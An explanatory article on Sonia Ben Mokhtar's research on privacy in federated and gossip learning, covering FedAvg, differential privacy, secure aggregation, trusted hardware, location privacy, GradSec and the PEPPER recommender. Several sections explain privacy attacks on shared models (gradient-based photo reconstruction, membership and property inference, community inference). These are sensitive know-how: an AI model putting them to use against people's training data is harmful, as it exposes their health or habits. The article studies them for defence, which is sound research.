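# Sonia Ben Mokhtar's research on privacy in federated and decentralized machine learning

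## From private web search and location data to shared learning, 2009 to 2021

Sonia Ben Mokhtar is a computer scientist in Lyon who works on distributed systems, in which many computers do one job together and some of them may be used to cheat or spy on the rest. Machine learning can now be done this way, with phones or browsers jointly training a model while each person's data stay on their own device. This helps privacy, as people usually say, but only up to a point, because a trained model carries traces of its training data and whoever receives the model can look for them. Since 2021, a large part of Ben Mokhtar's research, nearly all of it with students and colleagues, has examined how much information leaks this way and what trade-offs come with reducing the leaks.

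Ben Mokhtar received her PhD from Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris in 2007, then spent two years at University College London, as she writes in *Sonia Ben Mokhtar*, her profile on the site of REDEEM, a French project on decentralized learning. In October 2009 she joined CNRS, France's national research organisation, at the LIRIS computer science laboratory, where she is now a research director. She has led the laboratory's distributed systems and information retrieval group, DRIM, since 2017, and LIRIS's *Team DRIM* page, which includes papers from autumn 2026, still lists her as coordinator. She also directs France's national cybersecurity research programme for CNRS, alongside Ludovic Mé of the computer science institute Inria and Géraud Canet of the CEA, the atomic and alternative energy commission. She held that post in August 2026, according to CNRS's *Renforcer la cybersécurité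 pour permettre la souveraineté numérique* (2026). The programme has €65 million for 2022 to 2029.

### Training a model without pooling the data

In federated learning each participant computes model updates on their own data and a central server combines them. The standard recipe is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017. The server sends the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights, to some of the participants. Each of them trains it for a while on their own records and sends the changed weights back. The server then takes an average in which participants count in proportion to the number of records they hold:

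$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that participant $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of records that participant holds, and $n$ is the total number of records across all $K$ participants.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1.0, and two participants. Alice has 10 records, and training on them moves the weight to 1.4. Bob has 30, and training on his moves it to 0.8. The server computes 10/40 × 1.4 + 30/40 × 0.8 = 0.95, and the next round starts from that value.

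Averaging works best when participants' data are similar. In their lecture slides *Privacy in machine learning*, Frindel and Boutet (2023) explain that FedAvg then produces a model close to one trained on the pooled data, but that when the data differ, each local model drifts towards its owner's records and the averaged model performs worse. Taking fewer training steps between averages reduces the drift but slows learning. These differences plausibly matter for privacy too, since an unusual person's update stands out from the others.

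Gossip learning is the asynchronous form of decentralized learning, which is any collaborative training without a central server. Participants send models directly to a few others and merge what they receive. Each participant has a view, the set of other participants they can currently send to. In one gossip step Alice, whose model has a weight of 1.4, picks Bob from her view and sends him her model. Bob averages her weight with his own 0.8 to get 1.1, trains the resulting model on his records and later sends it to someone in his own view. Alice's weight stays at 1.4 until she receives a model. The participants may never all hold the same model at once, but their models tend to become more similar after many exchanges. Gossip learning removes the one party that sees everyone's updates, but it reveals Alice's model to Bob, whom she may not know.

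### What a model gives away, and to whom

Sara Bouchenak, a professor at INSA Lyon and a member of DRIM, coordinates ANR's *CITADEL* project on federated learning for digital health. In her project summary, she calls keeping data local a first step that "is not sufficient", because attackers can target the model parameters that participants share.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the model predicts a number $y$ from a list of features $x$ by the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and training tries to reduce the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$. One training step on one record changes the weights by

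$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(w \cdot x - y)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The change is the record itself, multiplied by a single number. If $x$ is a row of ones and zeros for the films somebody has watched, then the weights that moved are exactly those films (unless the prediction happened to be perfect, in which case nothing moved). Larger batches of records and deeper networks blur the picture. They do not reliably erase it.

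In a more modest attack, called membership inference, the attacker tries only to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Most models fit their training records better than new ones, so the attacker computes the model's error on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is unusually low. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If a clinic trained the model on patients with a particular illness, learning that someone's record was included amounts to learning their diagnosis.

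An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn private facts from the data it handles. Researchers call this attacker a curious server if it runs the federated server, and a curious peer if it is one of the participants. A Byzantine participant may deviate from the protocol in any way. If Bob returns 100 instead of 0.8, the average in the example jumps from 0.95 to 75.35, which ruins the model for everyone.

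Against the curious there are three main defences, and Ben Mokhtar's group has used all of them. Differential privacy is a guarantee, usually obtained by adding noise, that one record changes the probabilities of an output only slightly. A randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

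The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure and is zero in the strictest version. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1, so an observer learns almost nothing about any single record. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, and the guarantee alone provides very little protection.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the participants' updates but no single update. In the example, Alice would contribute 10 × 1.4 = 14 and Bob 30 × 0.8 = 24. They first agree on a secret random number, say 1,000. Alice adds it and sends 1,014, while Bob subtracts it and sends −976. The server adds the two to get 38 and divides by 40, which gives the same 0.95 without revealing either contribution to the server. (Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large number, so that a masked value looks random.) However,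 Bob can subtract his own 24 from the total and recover Alice's 14, so the method protects people only in larger groups. It also prevents the server from detecting cheating, because the server can't inspect individual updates. Ben Mokhtar and her colleagues directly addressed this conflict between privacy and detecting cheating in 2025 and 2026.

The remaining defence is a hardware one, the trusted execution environment. This is a part of a processor that hides its code and data from the rest of the device, including the operating system. Intel builds one, called SGX, into its server processors, and also built it into new PC processors until the early 2020s. Phones usually use ARM's TrustZone. Computation inside the environment needs no added noise, so it loses no accuracy, but memory is often limited. Users also have to trust the manufacturer, and an attacker may find a side channel, an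 indirect signal such as timing that reveals what happens inside.

Frindel and Boutet write that noise "drastically reduces accuracy" and that cryptography brings heavy overhead. The claim about noise is too strong as a general rule, because the loss of accuracy depends on ε and on how many people the noise is spread across, but it fairly describes what a designer worries about.

### Free riders, search queries and location traces

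Ben Mokhtar worked on reliable distributed systems well before she published on federated learning. LIRIS's list of her publications, *Sonia Ben Mokhtar*, includes work on spam in gossip networks from 2010 and on tolerating Byzantine machines from 2013. Her 2017 habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, is titled *Contributions To Building Reliable Distributed Systems*.

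Gossip in those papers meant spreading content such as a video stream by having every computer pass pieces to a few random others. The weak point is free riders, who take pieces and forward none. Ben Mokhtar, Jérémie Decouchant and Vivien Quéma designed AcTinG (2014) to catch free riders even when they cover for one another. Each participant keeps a log of exchanges that they cannot rewrite undetected, and other participants audit it. In a test with 400 participants on 100 machines, all messages arrived despite the colluders. The protocol also never accused an honest participant, whereas an earlier system for catching colluders often did.

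The audits compromised privacy, because a log of who sent what to whom reveals people's interests. PAG (2016), by the same three researchers and Albin Petit, tried to make participants accountable while protecting their privacy. Its monitors use homomorphic cryptography, which allows calculations on data in disguised form, to check that a participant forwarded what they received without learning what it was. Secure aggregation with a dishonest participant poses nearly the same problem, with models in place of pieces of video. In both cases, someone must check participants' behaviour, and the obvious way is to look at what they wanted to keep private.

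The work on web search introduced the secure hardware used in the later work on shared learning. A search engine can build a detailed profile from a person's queries, and hiding the sender's address offers weak protection because the queries themselves can reveal who sent them. *SimAttack* (2016), which Petit wrote with Ben Mokhtar, Boutet and others, demonstrated this by comparing anonymous queries with profiles built from users' past searches. X-Search (2017) put a proxy inside an SGX enclave, a protected region of an Intel processor. The proxy mixes the user's query with other people's real past queries, sends them all to the search engine and filters the results. The machine's operator cannot see which query was genuine.

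CYCLOSA (2018) removed the central proxy used in X-Search. Users run a browser extension with its own enclave, and the extensions relay one another's queries together with fake ones. The number of fakes rises with the sensitivity of the query, so a search about an illness gets more of them than a search about the weather. Because the genuine query travels separately from the fakes, its results are not mixed with theirs. The move from federated to gossip learning also removes a central server, and it raises the same question of what a stranger's computer may see when it handles someone else's data. CYCLOSA processes queries inside the enclave on the stranger's computer, where the stranger cannot read them.

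In 2013 Miguel Andrés and colleagues adapted differential privacy to location data under the name geo-indistinguishability. A phone moves each reported position in a random direction by a random distance, so that two real positions $d$ metres apart yield any given report with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon d}$. The average displacement is $2/\varepsilon$, or 200 metres when ε = 0.01 per metre. In 2014 Vincent Primault, Ben Mokhtar, Cédric Lauradoux and Lionel Brunie tested the method on real location traces. They found that a service collecting the noisy positions could still find most of the places where people regularly stopped, and they used those places to re-identify at least 63% of users even under heavy noise. This does not contradict the mathematical guarantee, which limits what a single report reveals, because a person who sits at home all evening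 sends many reports from the same spot.

After that result, measuring privacy by running an attack made sense. ALP (2016) did this repeatedly, adjusting a protection method's settings until the data met chosen targets for privacy and usefulness. PULP (2017), by Sophie Cerf, Primault, Boutet, Ben Mokhtar and five others, replaced much of the trial and error with a model of each user.

PULP works with two protection methods, geo-indistinguishability and Promesse. Promesse, which Primault, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues also developed, keeps a person's route but spaces the points evenly and rewrites the times, so that the person seems to travel at constant speed and the stops disappear. To score privacy, the researchers search both the original and the protected trace for points of interest, which are small areas where the user lingered, such as a home or a clinic. The fewer of the original places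 they find in the protected trace, the higher the privacy. To score utility, they divide the map into cells and measure how well the cells in the protected trace match those in the original.

Repeating this at several noise levels gives two curves for each user, one for privacy and one for utility. PULP fits a formula to each curve and solves for the method and setting that suit the balance the user asked for. Each user needs separate curves because somebody whose home and office lie in different districts needs different noise from somebody who spends the whole week in one street. In tests on 770 users from four collections of real traces, PULP was orders of magnitude faster than searching for the settings without a model.

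The scores are only as good as the attack and the use of the data they are based on. Even if a trace hides every stop, another method may still identify its owner. In the same year, Mohamed Maouche, Ben Mokhtar and Bouchenak published AP-Attack, which re-identifies people by comparing heat maps of where they spend their time. The utility score doesn't help a traffic planner who needs to know when people moved. In *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2019), a survey with Primault, Boutet and Brunie, Ben Mokhtar treated privacy, utility and computing performance as separate things that an evaluation has to report. Her later papers on machine learning use much the same scheme, but they test privacy with membership inference instead of a search for stopping places, and measure utility by accuracy instead of map cells.

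### Colleagues and projects

Antoine Boutet, of Inria's Privatics team and the CITI laboratory in Lyon, regularly worked with Ben Mokhtar in this earlier period. The LIRIS list, which is incomplete, has fourteen joint entries from 2016 to 2021, all on location data or web search. Some grew out of Priva'Mov, a regional project that recorded people's movements through several phone sensors at once. Boutet has also worked on federated learning. INSA Lyon's *TRUSTY-IA* describes a project on the subject that Boutet led from 2021 to 2023 with Pennsylvania State University, and the slides with Frindel present MixNN, in which a proxy swaps neural network layers between participants before the server sees them. Swapping doesn't change the average of each layer, so the resulting model is unchanged, but the server no longer receives any one person's complete update.

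Other colleagues brought her earlier research into machine learning. Bouchenak and Maouche had worked on location privacy. Bouchenak and Ben Mokhtar wrote EDEN (2021), which used federated learning to assess the risk in a location trace, with Besma Khalfoun and Vlad Nitu, a CNRS researcher in DRIM. Valerio Schiavoni of the University of Neuchâtel, who had worked on X-Search and CYCLOSA, joined Ben Mokhtar again for GradSec (2021), which runs part of the training inside a phone's protected hardware. Aurélien Bellet, who led a project at Inria Lille on the theory of gossip and differential privacy, brought that theory to the collaboration and co-wrote the recommender system PEPPER (2022). César Sabater and Mark Coates later worked with her on private computation without a server. Sabater also co-wrote the 2025 study of how the communication network affects leaks.

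The French-German project PRIMaTE funded part of the work on hardware. It aimed to split an online service into compartments, each in its own trusted execution environment with as little data as possible, so that an attacker who broke into one might learn parts of a profile but not whose it was. Télécom SudParis led the French side from June 2018 to December 2021. Ben Mokhtar was the scientific leader for INSA Lyon, which lists €142,000 of funding for the project. Rüdiger Kapitza, a co-author of CYCLOSA, held the German grant, and DFG's *PRIMaTE* lists Ben Mokhtar and Gaël Thomas as the French partners.

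RedChainLab is a joint laboratory of DRIM and iExec Blockchain Tech, a small Lyon company that runs a marketplace for computing power. According to RedChainLab, its aim is a blockchain-based cloud infrastructure without a central operator. Machine learning is a secondary but productive topic there. RedChainLab's list of PhD students includes one whom Ben Mokhtar has supervised since January 2022 on privacy-preserving machine learning. Anthony Simonet-Boulogne, one of iExec's investigators in the laboratory, co-authored the work on the community inference attack, which finds participants with shared interests by comparing their models.

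REDEEM is the project closest to her current subject. It is part of a national AI research programme funded by the state investment plan France 2030. The programme began in March 2024 with €73 million for nine projects over six years, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). The work plan in REDEEM's *Resilient, Decentralized, and Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* starts with decentralized training among honest participants, then covers privacy attacks and Byzantine attacks, then the trade-offs between resilience, performance and privacy, and ends with prototypes. Ben Mokhtar takes part through DRIM, whose partners are two teams at the CEA, two at Inria and one at École Polytechnique, plus an associated game theory group that receives no budget. Cédric Gouy-Pailler of the CEA coordinates the project. REDEEM's *Publications* includes her papers with Sabater,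 Maouche, Coates and Simonet-Boulogne.

This circle of researchers is small. REDEEM met two other French projects in Rennes in February 2026. The programme in REDEEM's *Atelier aux Transnumériques 2026* (2026) lists Maouche, Sabater and the DRIM researcher Ousmane Touat as speakers on decentralized computation, with Bellet and Boutet sharing a slot on auditing the privacy of AI models.

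## Protecting the participant's device, 2021 to 2022

Choosing a protection method and settings for a location trace, the problem PULP addressed, usually meant sending the raw trace to a trusted server. The server tested several options, but it also had access to everything the person wanted to hide. Ben Mokhtar and Bouchenak supervised Khalfoun's doctoral thesis (2022), which developed a way to make the choice without the server. MOOD, the earliest system in the thesis, still needed the server. *EDEN* (Khalfoun, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2021) moved the choice onto the phone, using federated learning as a privacy tool.

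In EDEN, phones jointly train a re-identification model, which takes an anonymous trace and guesses whose it is. Suppose Alice's phone is about to send a trace to a service that maps air pollution. The phone applies several protection methods to the trace, at several settings, and runs the model on each result. It discards the versions that the model still attributes to Alice, then picks the remaining version that best balances privacy and utility. The raw trace never leaves the phone. In *Survey of Federated Learning Models for Spatial-Temporal Mobility Applications* (2023), Belal, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other way to assess the risk of re-identification without a trusted party.

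Khalfoun and colleagues tested EDEN on five datasets of real traces and found that it balanced privacy and utility better than existing methods. Those five probably include the four the group used to test PULP. According to LIRIS's *Location Privacy*, 536 of the 770 people in those four are cab drivers in San Francisco, so an average over all users would mostly reflect those drivers. In *Quantifying fairness of federated learning LPPM models* (2022), Ben Salem, Khalfoun, Ben Mokhtar and Afra Mashhadi examined whether a federated protection model treats people evenly, by comparing how similar users' data were before and after it processed them.

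EDEN gives every participant a copy of a model that recognises people by their movements, and such a model is an attack tool. The phones also have to send updates to train it, so EDEN has the same privacy leaks as other federated learning systems.

### An attacker inside the phone

Secure aggregation and added noise can hide a participant's update from the server, but not from software on the phone that reads the update before it is sent. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar, Nitu and Schiavoni, 2022) addresses this threat with GradSec, which runs part of the training in the phone's trusted execution environment.

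The researchers assume an attacker who is honest-but-curious but has physical access to the device and root privileges, the highest level of control over an operating system. This attacker can read ordinary memory. They also assume that the server is already safe, because it either uses trusted hardware such as SGX or sees only aggregated updates.

The attacker in this description could be someone who has infected Alice's phone with malware to get her data, or Alice herself, studying the shared model to learn about the other participants. GradSec protects Alice in the first case and the other participants in the second. The second protection works only if every phone has the shield, because even one phone without it receives the whole model unprotected. The honest-but-curious assumption excludes Byzantine participants, and GradSec doesn't protect against attacks that need only the finished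 model's outputs.

A gradient is the list of numbers that sets how far, and in which direction, a training step moves each weight. Neural networks leak much as the earlier weighted-sum model did, but layer by layer. For a dense layer, in which every input feeds every output, the gradient is

$$dW_l = \delta_l\, A_{l-1}$$

where $A_{l-1}$ is the input that layer $l$ receives from the layer before it, and $\delta_l$ is the layer's share of the error in the prediction. An attacker with root privileges can watch the phone compute these quantities. It is easier still to compare the weights before and after a step:

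$$dW_l = \frac{W_l^{t} - W_l^{t+1}}{\eta}$$

For each layer it protects, GradSec keeps the weights, inputs, outputs and error terms inside the trusted environment along with the gradient, and does the calculations there. Hiding only the gradient would not protect it, because it can be calculated from the change in the weights. If a weight moves from 0.50 to 0.48 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the gradient was 0.2.

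Ait Messaoud and colleagues adapted three published attacks to run on a participant's device. To reconstruct a photo, the attacker starts from a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the observed one. To infer whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference, the attacker needs some records that were in the data and some that were not. They train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their gradients, then apply it to the record in question.

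In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the training data that is irrelevant to the model's task, such as the gender of the people in the photos. The attacker uses copies of the model saved over many rounds to compute gradients on batches with and without the property, then trains a classifier on those gradients. Subtracting one round's shared model from the next gives the participants' combined update, and the classifier estimates whether the data that produced it had the property.

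### Fitting a network into 3 to 5 MB

TrustZone divides a phone's processor into a normal world, which runs Android and ordinary apps, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The secure world typically has only 3 to 5 MB of memory, which training must share with any other trusted applications on the phone. LeNet-5, the small image classifier used in most of the experiments, has four convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and one dense layer, which assigns the category. The researchers' memory measurements for its five layers add up to almost 3 MB. Larger networks would not fit, so someone has to decide which layers are most important to protect.

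DarkneTZ, which Fan Mo and colleagues published in 2020, let developers shield some layers of a network, but only consecutive ones. That works against a single simple attack. Reconstruction depends heavily on the early layers, which pick up edges and other fine detail, and shielding layer 2 of LeNet-5 is enough to spoil it. Membership inference gets most of its information from the last layer, layer 5. To stop both attacks, DarkneTZ has to shield layers 2 through 5, although layers 3 and 4 are included only because they lie between the other two.

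Static GradSec removes the requirement that protected layers be consecutive. The server fixes the protected layers before training starts, and they can be in two separate places, so GradSec can protect layers 2 and 5 without also protecting layers 3 and 4. PPFL, from Mo's group, instead trains one layer at a time entirely inside the trusted environment. This protects every layer, but it changes the federated protocol and takes much longer.

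Property inference is harder to stop because every layer contributes to the attack. Shielding any single layer of LeNet-5 made no difference. Dynamic GradSec therefore protects a small window of consecutive layers and moves it between rounds. In the best setting for a window of two, it covered layers 1 and 2 in 20% of rounds, layers 2 and 3 in 10%, layers 3 and 4 in 60%, and layers 4 and 5 in 10%. The researchers chose these proportions by testing many schedules against trained attack models and keeping the one that reduced the attack's success most. The schedule is the new part, since DarkneTZ could already protect the layers at each window position and the researchers ran this mode on unmodified DarkneTZ code.

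They measured the overhead by training LeNet-5 on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, used in place of a phone. The training data was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories.

| Layers shielded | Training time per round | Secure memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 s | 0 |
| 2 to 5 (DarkneTZ) | 8.1 s | 1.84 MB |
| 2 and 5 (static GradSec) | 7.4 s | 1.27 MB |
| Moving window of two (dynamic GradSec) | 3.5 s on average | 1.69 MB at most |

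When defending against both reconstruction and membership inference, static GradSec cuts training time by 8.3% and the trusted code and memory by 30% compared with DarkneTZ. The time saving is small because both systems must shield layer 5, which has 76,800 weights. Just setting aside secure memory for that layer takes 4.68 seconds, while leaving layers 3 and 4 unshielded saves only about 0.7 seconds. Dynamic GradSec shields layer 5 in only a tenth of the rounds, so it cuts training time by 56.7% when defending against property inference. It saves only 8% in memory because the phone still needs room for the largest window. The abstract's "up to 30% and 56%" combines the memory saving from static GradSec with the time saving from dynamic GradSec.

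Compared with no protection at all, static GradSec makes training more than three times as slow. The dynamic mode adds a little under 60%.

### How much still gets out

The attacker recovered recognisable images from LeNet-5 when it was unprotected, but only blurry images far from the originals when layer 2 was shielded. The same attack on AlexNet, a larger image network, never produced a clear picture even without protection, so that test is weaker evidence of how well the defence works.

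The researchers scored the other two attacks by AUC. For membership inference, this is the chance that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random one from outside the training set, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Shielding layer 5 of LeNet-5 lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, which still lets an attacker learn a lot. Shielding all three dense layers of AlexNet worked better, lowering it from 0.79 to 0.59.

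For property inference, they used LeNet-5 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photos. Without protection, the attack scored 0.99. Permanently shielding layers 2 to 5 lowered the score to 0.85, and the moving window lowered it to 0.78 with only two layers shielded at a time. Windows of three and four layers gave 0.77 and 0.80, so shielding more layers added almost no protection. GradSec is clearly better than DarkneTZ here, in both overhead and privacy, but the attack still partly works at 0.78.

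The low-overhead settings don't combine into a single defense against all three attacks either. The moving window leaves layer 2 exposed in 70% of rounds, and a reconstruction attack needs only one. Static GradSec protects layer 2 in every round, but the researchers did not test protecting layers 2 and 5 against property inference. Of the settings they tested, only the block of four layers, which had a high overhead, defended against all three attacks on LeNet-5.

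Some of the protection may also depend on how they ran the tests. They simulated the shield by deleting the protected layers' gradients from the attacker's data, rather than attacking a working TrustZone device. This assumes that the hardware leaks nothing. In the property test, they replaced the missing gradients with averages. A cleverer attacker could compare the last visible copy of a layer with the next visible one to recover the sum of the updates in between, which is less detailed than each separate update but probably better than an average.

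A more basic problem is that GradSec, as described, can leave the photo itself exposed. GradSec keeps training data in encrypted storage between rounds and protects the inputs of shielded layers during training. But when it shields only layers 2 and 5, layer 1 runs in ordinary memory, and its input is the photo. An attacker with root privileges could read the photo from memory at the right moment, without having to reconstruct it. Shielding layer 1 as well would close this gap with modest overhead for LeNet-5, though the researchers do not discuss it.

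In AlexNet, the researchers recommend shielding the first dense layer if there is room for only one, but that layer is too large for TrustZone's memory. It has about 4.2 million weights, which take up 17 MB at the usual four bytes each, several times what TrustZone offers. The researchers measured overhead only on LeNet-5, so the AlexNet results show where a shield would help if it fitted.

GradSec's server also has to reject any device without suitable hardware, because admitting one would give its owner an unshielded copy of the model. The researchers left networks for text and speech, and mixed groups of devices, to future work. They offer no mathematical guarantee, and a new attack could do better than the three they tried.

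### Moving the training to the server

Later work has mostly confirmed the worry about small models. *TEESlice* (2024) used publicly available pre-trained models to attack five image networks. When layers were shielded the way DarkneTZ does it, membership inference was on average 1.28 times as accurate as for an attacker who saw only the model's outputs, and model stealing was 4.27 times as accurate. *TensorShield* (2025) found that shielding the last layer is often enough for simple models but not for complex ones. Both studies concern finished models running on a device, so they apply only indirectly to GradSec.

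*GDBR* (Zhang, 2024) studied a setting closer to GradSec's. Some federated systems encrypt only the last layer's gradients to save time, much as GradSec shields only that layer against membership inference. Zhang still recovered the private labels of the training data by working from an unencrypted layer towards the output. This is plausible because each layer's error term depends on that of the layer after it, so an unencrypted layer's gradients can reveal information about the encrypted one.

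More significantly, training itself has started to move off the phone. Newer server processors can protect a whole virtual machine instead of a small enclave. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) examines the speed of this approach. Daly, Xiao and colleagues at Google (2026) describe a system of this kind in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. It now trains models for Gboard, the Android keyboard. Phones encrypt their raw training data and upload it. A separate service, also running in trusted hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs on a list that each phone checked before uploading. The list is public, so outsiders can inspect the code and see how it adds noise for differential privacy.

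This avoids GradSec's central problem of fitting a network into a phone's secure memory. A curious participant no longer receives a new model every round, and old phones can take part. Google also reports faster training and better accuracy, with stronger privacy guarantees, than with its previous system. But the phone no longer computes an update, so by the usual definition this isn't federated learning. Google's researchers proposed a broader definition in 2024, under which participants keep control over who may process their data and how.

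Users now have to trust hardware in the data centre of the company they may want protection from. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) also relies on a server enclave, but participants audit it. Even with better hardware on either side, participants can still be dishonest. Vicente points out in *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) that a trusted environment on a participant's device can ensure that training runs correctly, but not that the training data are genuine.

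## A recommender system without a server, and the attack on it, 2022 to 2025

GradSec and EDEN both need a server to combine the participants' models. Ben Mokhtar also worked on *PEPPER* (Belal, Bellet and colleagues, 2022), a recommender system that uses gossip learning instead of a server and assumes that all its users are honest. Some of the same researchers then dropped that assumption and attacked the system. Belal worked on both projects as Ben Mokhtar's doctoral student at INSA Lyon and iExec, and defended his thesis in June 2025.

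A recommender system predicts what a person will like from what they and other people have liked before. Most of the experiments use a small model called generalized matrix factorization, or GMF. It describes each user $u$ and each item $j$ by a short list of numbers, an embedding, and in its simplest form it computes

$$\hat y_{u,j} = \sigma\big(h \cdot (e_u \odot e_j)\big).$$

Here $e_u$ and $e_j$ are the user and item embeddings, $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry, $h$ weights the results, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the embeddings and $h$ until the items a person chose score high. The user embedding becomes a compact summary of that person's taste. A second model, PRME-G, uses a person's current location to predict the next place they will visit.

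### Learning from people with similar taste

Earlier gossip systems tried to give every participant roughly the same model, which would work tolerably for everyone. PEPPER instead gives each participant a personalized model, on the reasoning that people want good recommendations for themselves and don't mind if their model is useless to others.

Each participant sets aside 15% of their records for judging other people's models, and another 15% for the final test. When a model arrives, the participant's device mixes each of the judging items with 100 random items that the user has never rated, and has the model rank them. The hit ratio is the share of the user's own items that reach the top of the list, say the top 20. The device scores its current model in the same way and merges the two in proportion to their scores:

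$$M = \frac{P_1 M_1 + P_2 M_2}{P_1 + P_2}$$

Suppose Bob's model has a single weight of 0.8 and places six of his ten judging films in the top 20, so $P_1 = 0.6$. Bob's device receives Alice's model, which has a weight of 1.4 and places four of the ten in the top 20, so $P_2 = 0.4$. The merged weight is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.04, a little closer to Bob's value than the plain average of 1.1. Bob's device then trains the merged model on his remaining records. A model that ranked films at random would score about 0.2 with a top 20, so it would still have some influence on the merged weight.

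PEPPER uses the scores a second time to choose neighbours. Each device remembers who sent the models that scored best. When it renews its view, it keeps some of those people and fills the remaining places at random. Both parts turned out to be necessary. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the average hit ratio was about 79% with the best mixture. It fell to 70.5% when nobody ever changed neighbours and to 75.5% when everybody replaced all of them each time. (The researchers describe the best mixture as 60% random neighbours, but their algorithm makes it 40%. The later attack experiments, which keep two neighbours out of three, fit the algorithm.)

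Belal and colleagues simulated PEPPER with 943 MovieLens users and with people who had checked in at places in New York, 1,083 of them on Foursquare and 718 on Gowalla. They compared it with three federated systems and three gossip systems. These are some of the average hit ratios for GMF with a top 20:

| System | Foursquare | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, with a server | 32.4% | 79.7% |
| FedFast, with a server that groups similar users | 37.1% | 82.8% |
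| Decentralized FedAvg | 37.0% | 74.9% |
| Decentralized Reptile | 38.6% | 70.2% |
| PEPPER | 45.9% | 79.3% |

PEPPER beat every gossip competitor, and on Foursquare it also beat the systems with a server. Foursquare users have few places in common, so a single model for all of them fits badly. MovieLens users overlap much more, and a server with access to everyone's models still has the advantage there.

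In the abstract of the August 2022 preprint, PEPPER's gain over other gossip systems is up to 9% on average and up to 21% for the worst-served users, but in the conclusion the figures are 8% and 30%. The 9% matches the 8.9-percentage-point gap between PEPPER and Decentralized FedAvg on Foursquare, but the best gossip competitor there was only about 7 points behind. The size of the gain for the worst-served users is less certain, though it is clear enough that they gained with GMF. With PRME-G, about 2.5% of participants had too little data for any of the gossip systems to help them.

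PEPPER also converged faster, needing 283 rounds of communication on average. That is 42% fewer than Decentralized Reptile (490) and 31% fewer than a method that favours models with more updates behind them (410). However, judging every incoming model takes time. For 69% of participants, the total computing time was about 54 seconds, roughly double that of the competing methods. The simulation also assumed that nobody leaves the network, which is optimistic for phones.

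The PEPPER paper assumed that every participant was honest, neither malicious nor curious. It acknowledged that known attacks on federated learning could well work against PEPPER and left the matter to future work. The assumption matters because PEPPER works by measuring shared taste. After a few weeks, Bob's device holds a ranked list of the people whose models best predict his choices. If he replaced his own films with a list of cancer clinics, for example, the same calculation would rank people by how likely they are to visit one.

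### From a useful score to an attack

The community inference attack does almost exactly that. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems*, describe an honest-but-curious attacker who picks a set of target items $V$ from the public catalogue and computes the average score that each participant's model gives them:

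$$s_u = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V}\hat y_{u,j}$$

The attacker then sorts the participants by $s_u$ and takes the top $K$ as the community. If the targets are two clinics, and Alice's model scores them 0.6 and 0.4 while Bob's scores them 0.2 and 0.1, Alice's average is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.15. If Alice's score is higher than nearly everyone else's, she is probably closer to the target group than they are. The attacker can infer little from the 0.5 alone, and Alice may never have been to either clinic.

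The attack needs little computation because it only compares models. An attacker could try to find the same people by running membership inference on each target item. That gives more precise information than the attacker needs, and the strongest membership attacks train many extra models to get it. It also misses people who share an interest but chose different items. Belal and colleagues tested membership inference and attribute inference, which guesses personal traits, as substitutes and found that both needed more computation and were less effective.

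The researchers consider three attackers. A curious server receives models from all participants, or from those it selects, in every round. A single curious peer in gossip learning receives only the models that others happen to send it. Colluding peers pool what they receive. Both kinds of peer may receive one model early in training and another much later, which makes the two models' scores hard to compare. To reduce this problem, the attacker averages over rounds instead of relying on the latest model.

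An example on Foursquare shows what an attacker might do with the result. The researchers trained a federated recommender of places and, acting as the server, used public place categories to look for people who often visit health-related locations. The attack picked out three users who made at least 68% of their daily visits to such places, compared with 6.7% for Foursquare users overall. With a narrower list of targets, the server could also estimate which places they visited, such as Elmhurst Hospital. The researchers call these users "health vulnerable" and warn that insurers could discriminate against them. The users may well be nurses, which would make the label wrong, but an insurer who acted on it could still harm them.

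### How much each attacker learns

To test the attack systematically, the researchers needed communities whose members were known. They used each user's training history in turn as the target list, and defined the true community as the 50 users whose histories overlapped with it most, measured by the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two histories combined. Accuracy is the fraction of those 50 users that the attacker identifies. The test is repeatable, but a whole viewing history contains far more information than a list compiled by hand, so attacks that use such lists, like the Foursquare one, may do better or worse than the averages.

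On MovieLens, guessing at random would find 5.3% of the community. The curious server found 57.4%, or about 29 of the 50 people. One curious peer found 14.6%, or about seven people. When 20% of the peers colluded, they found 45%.

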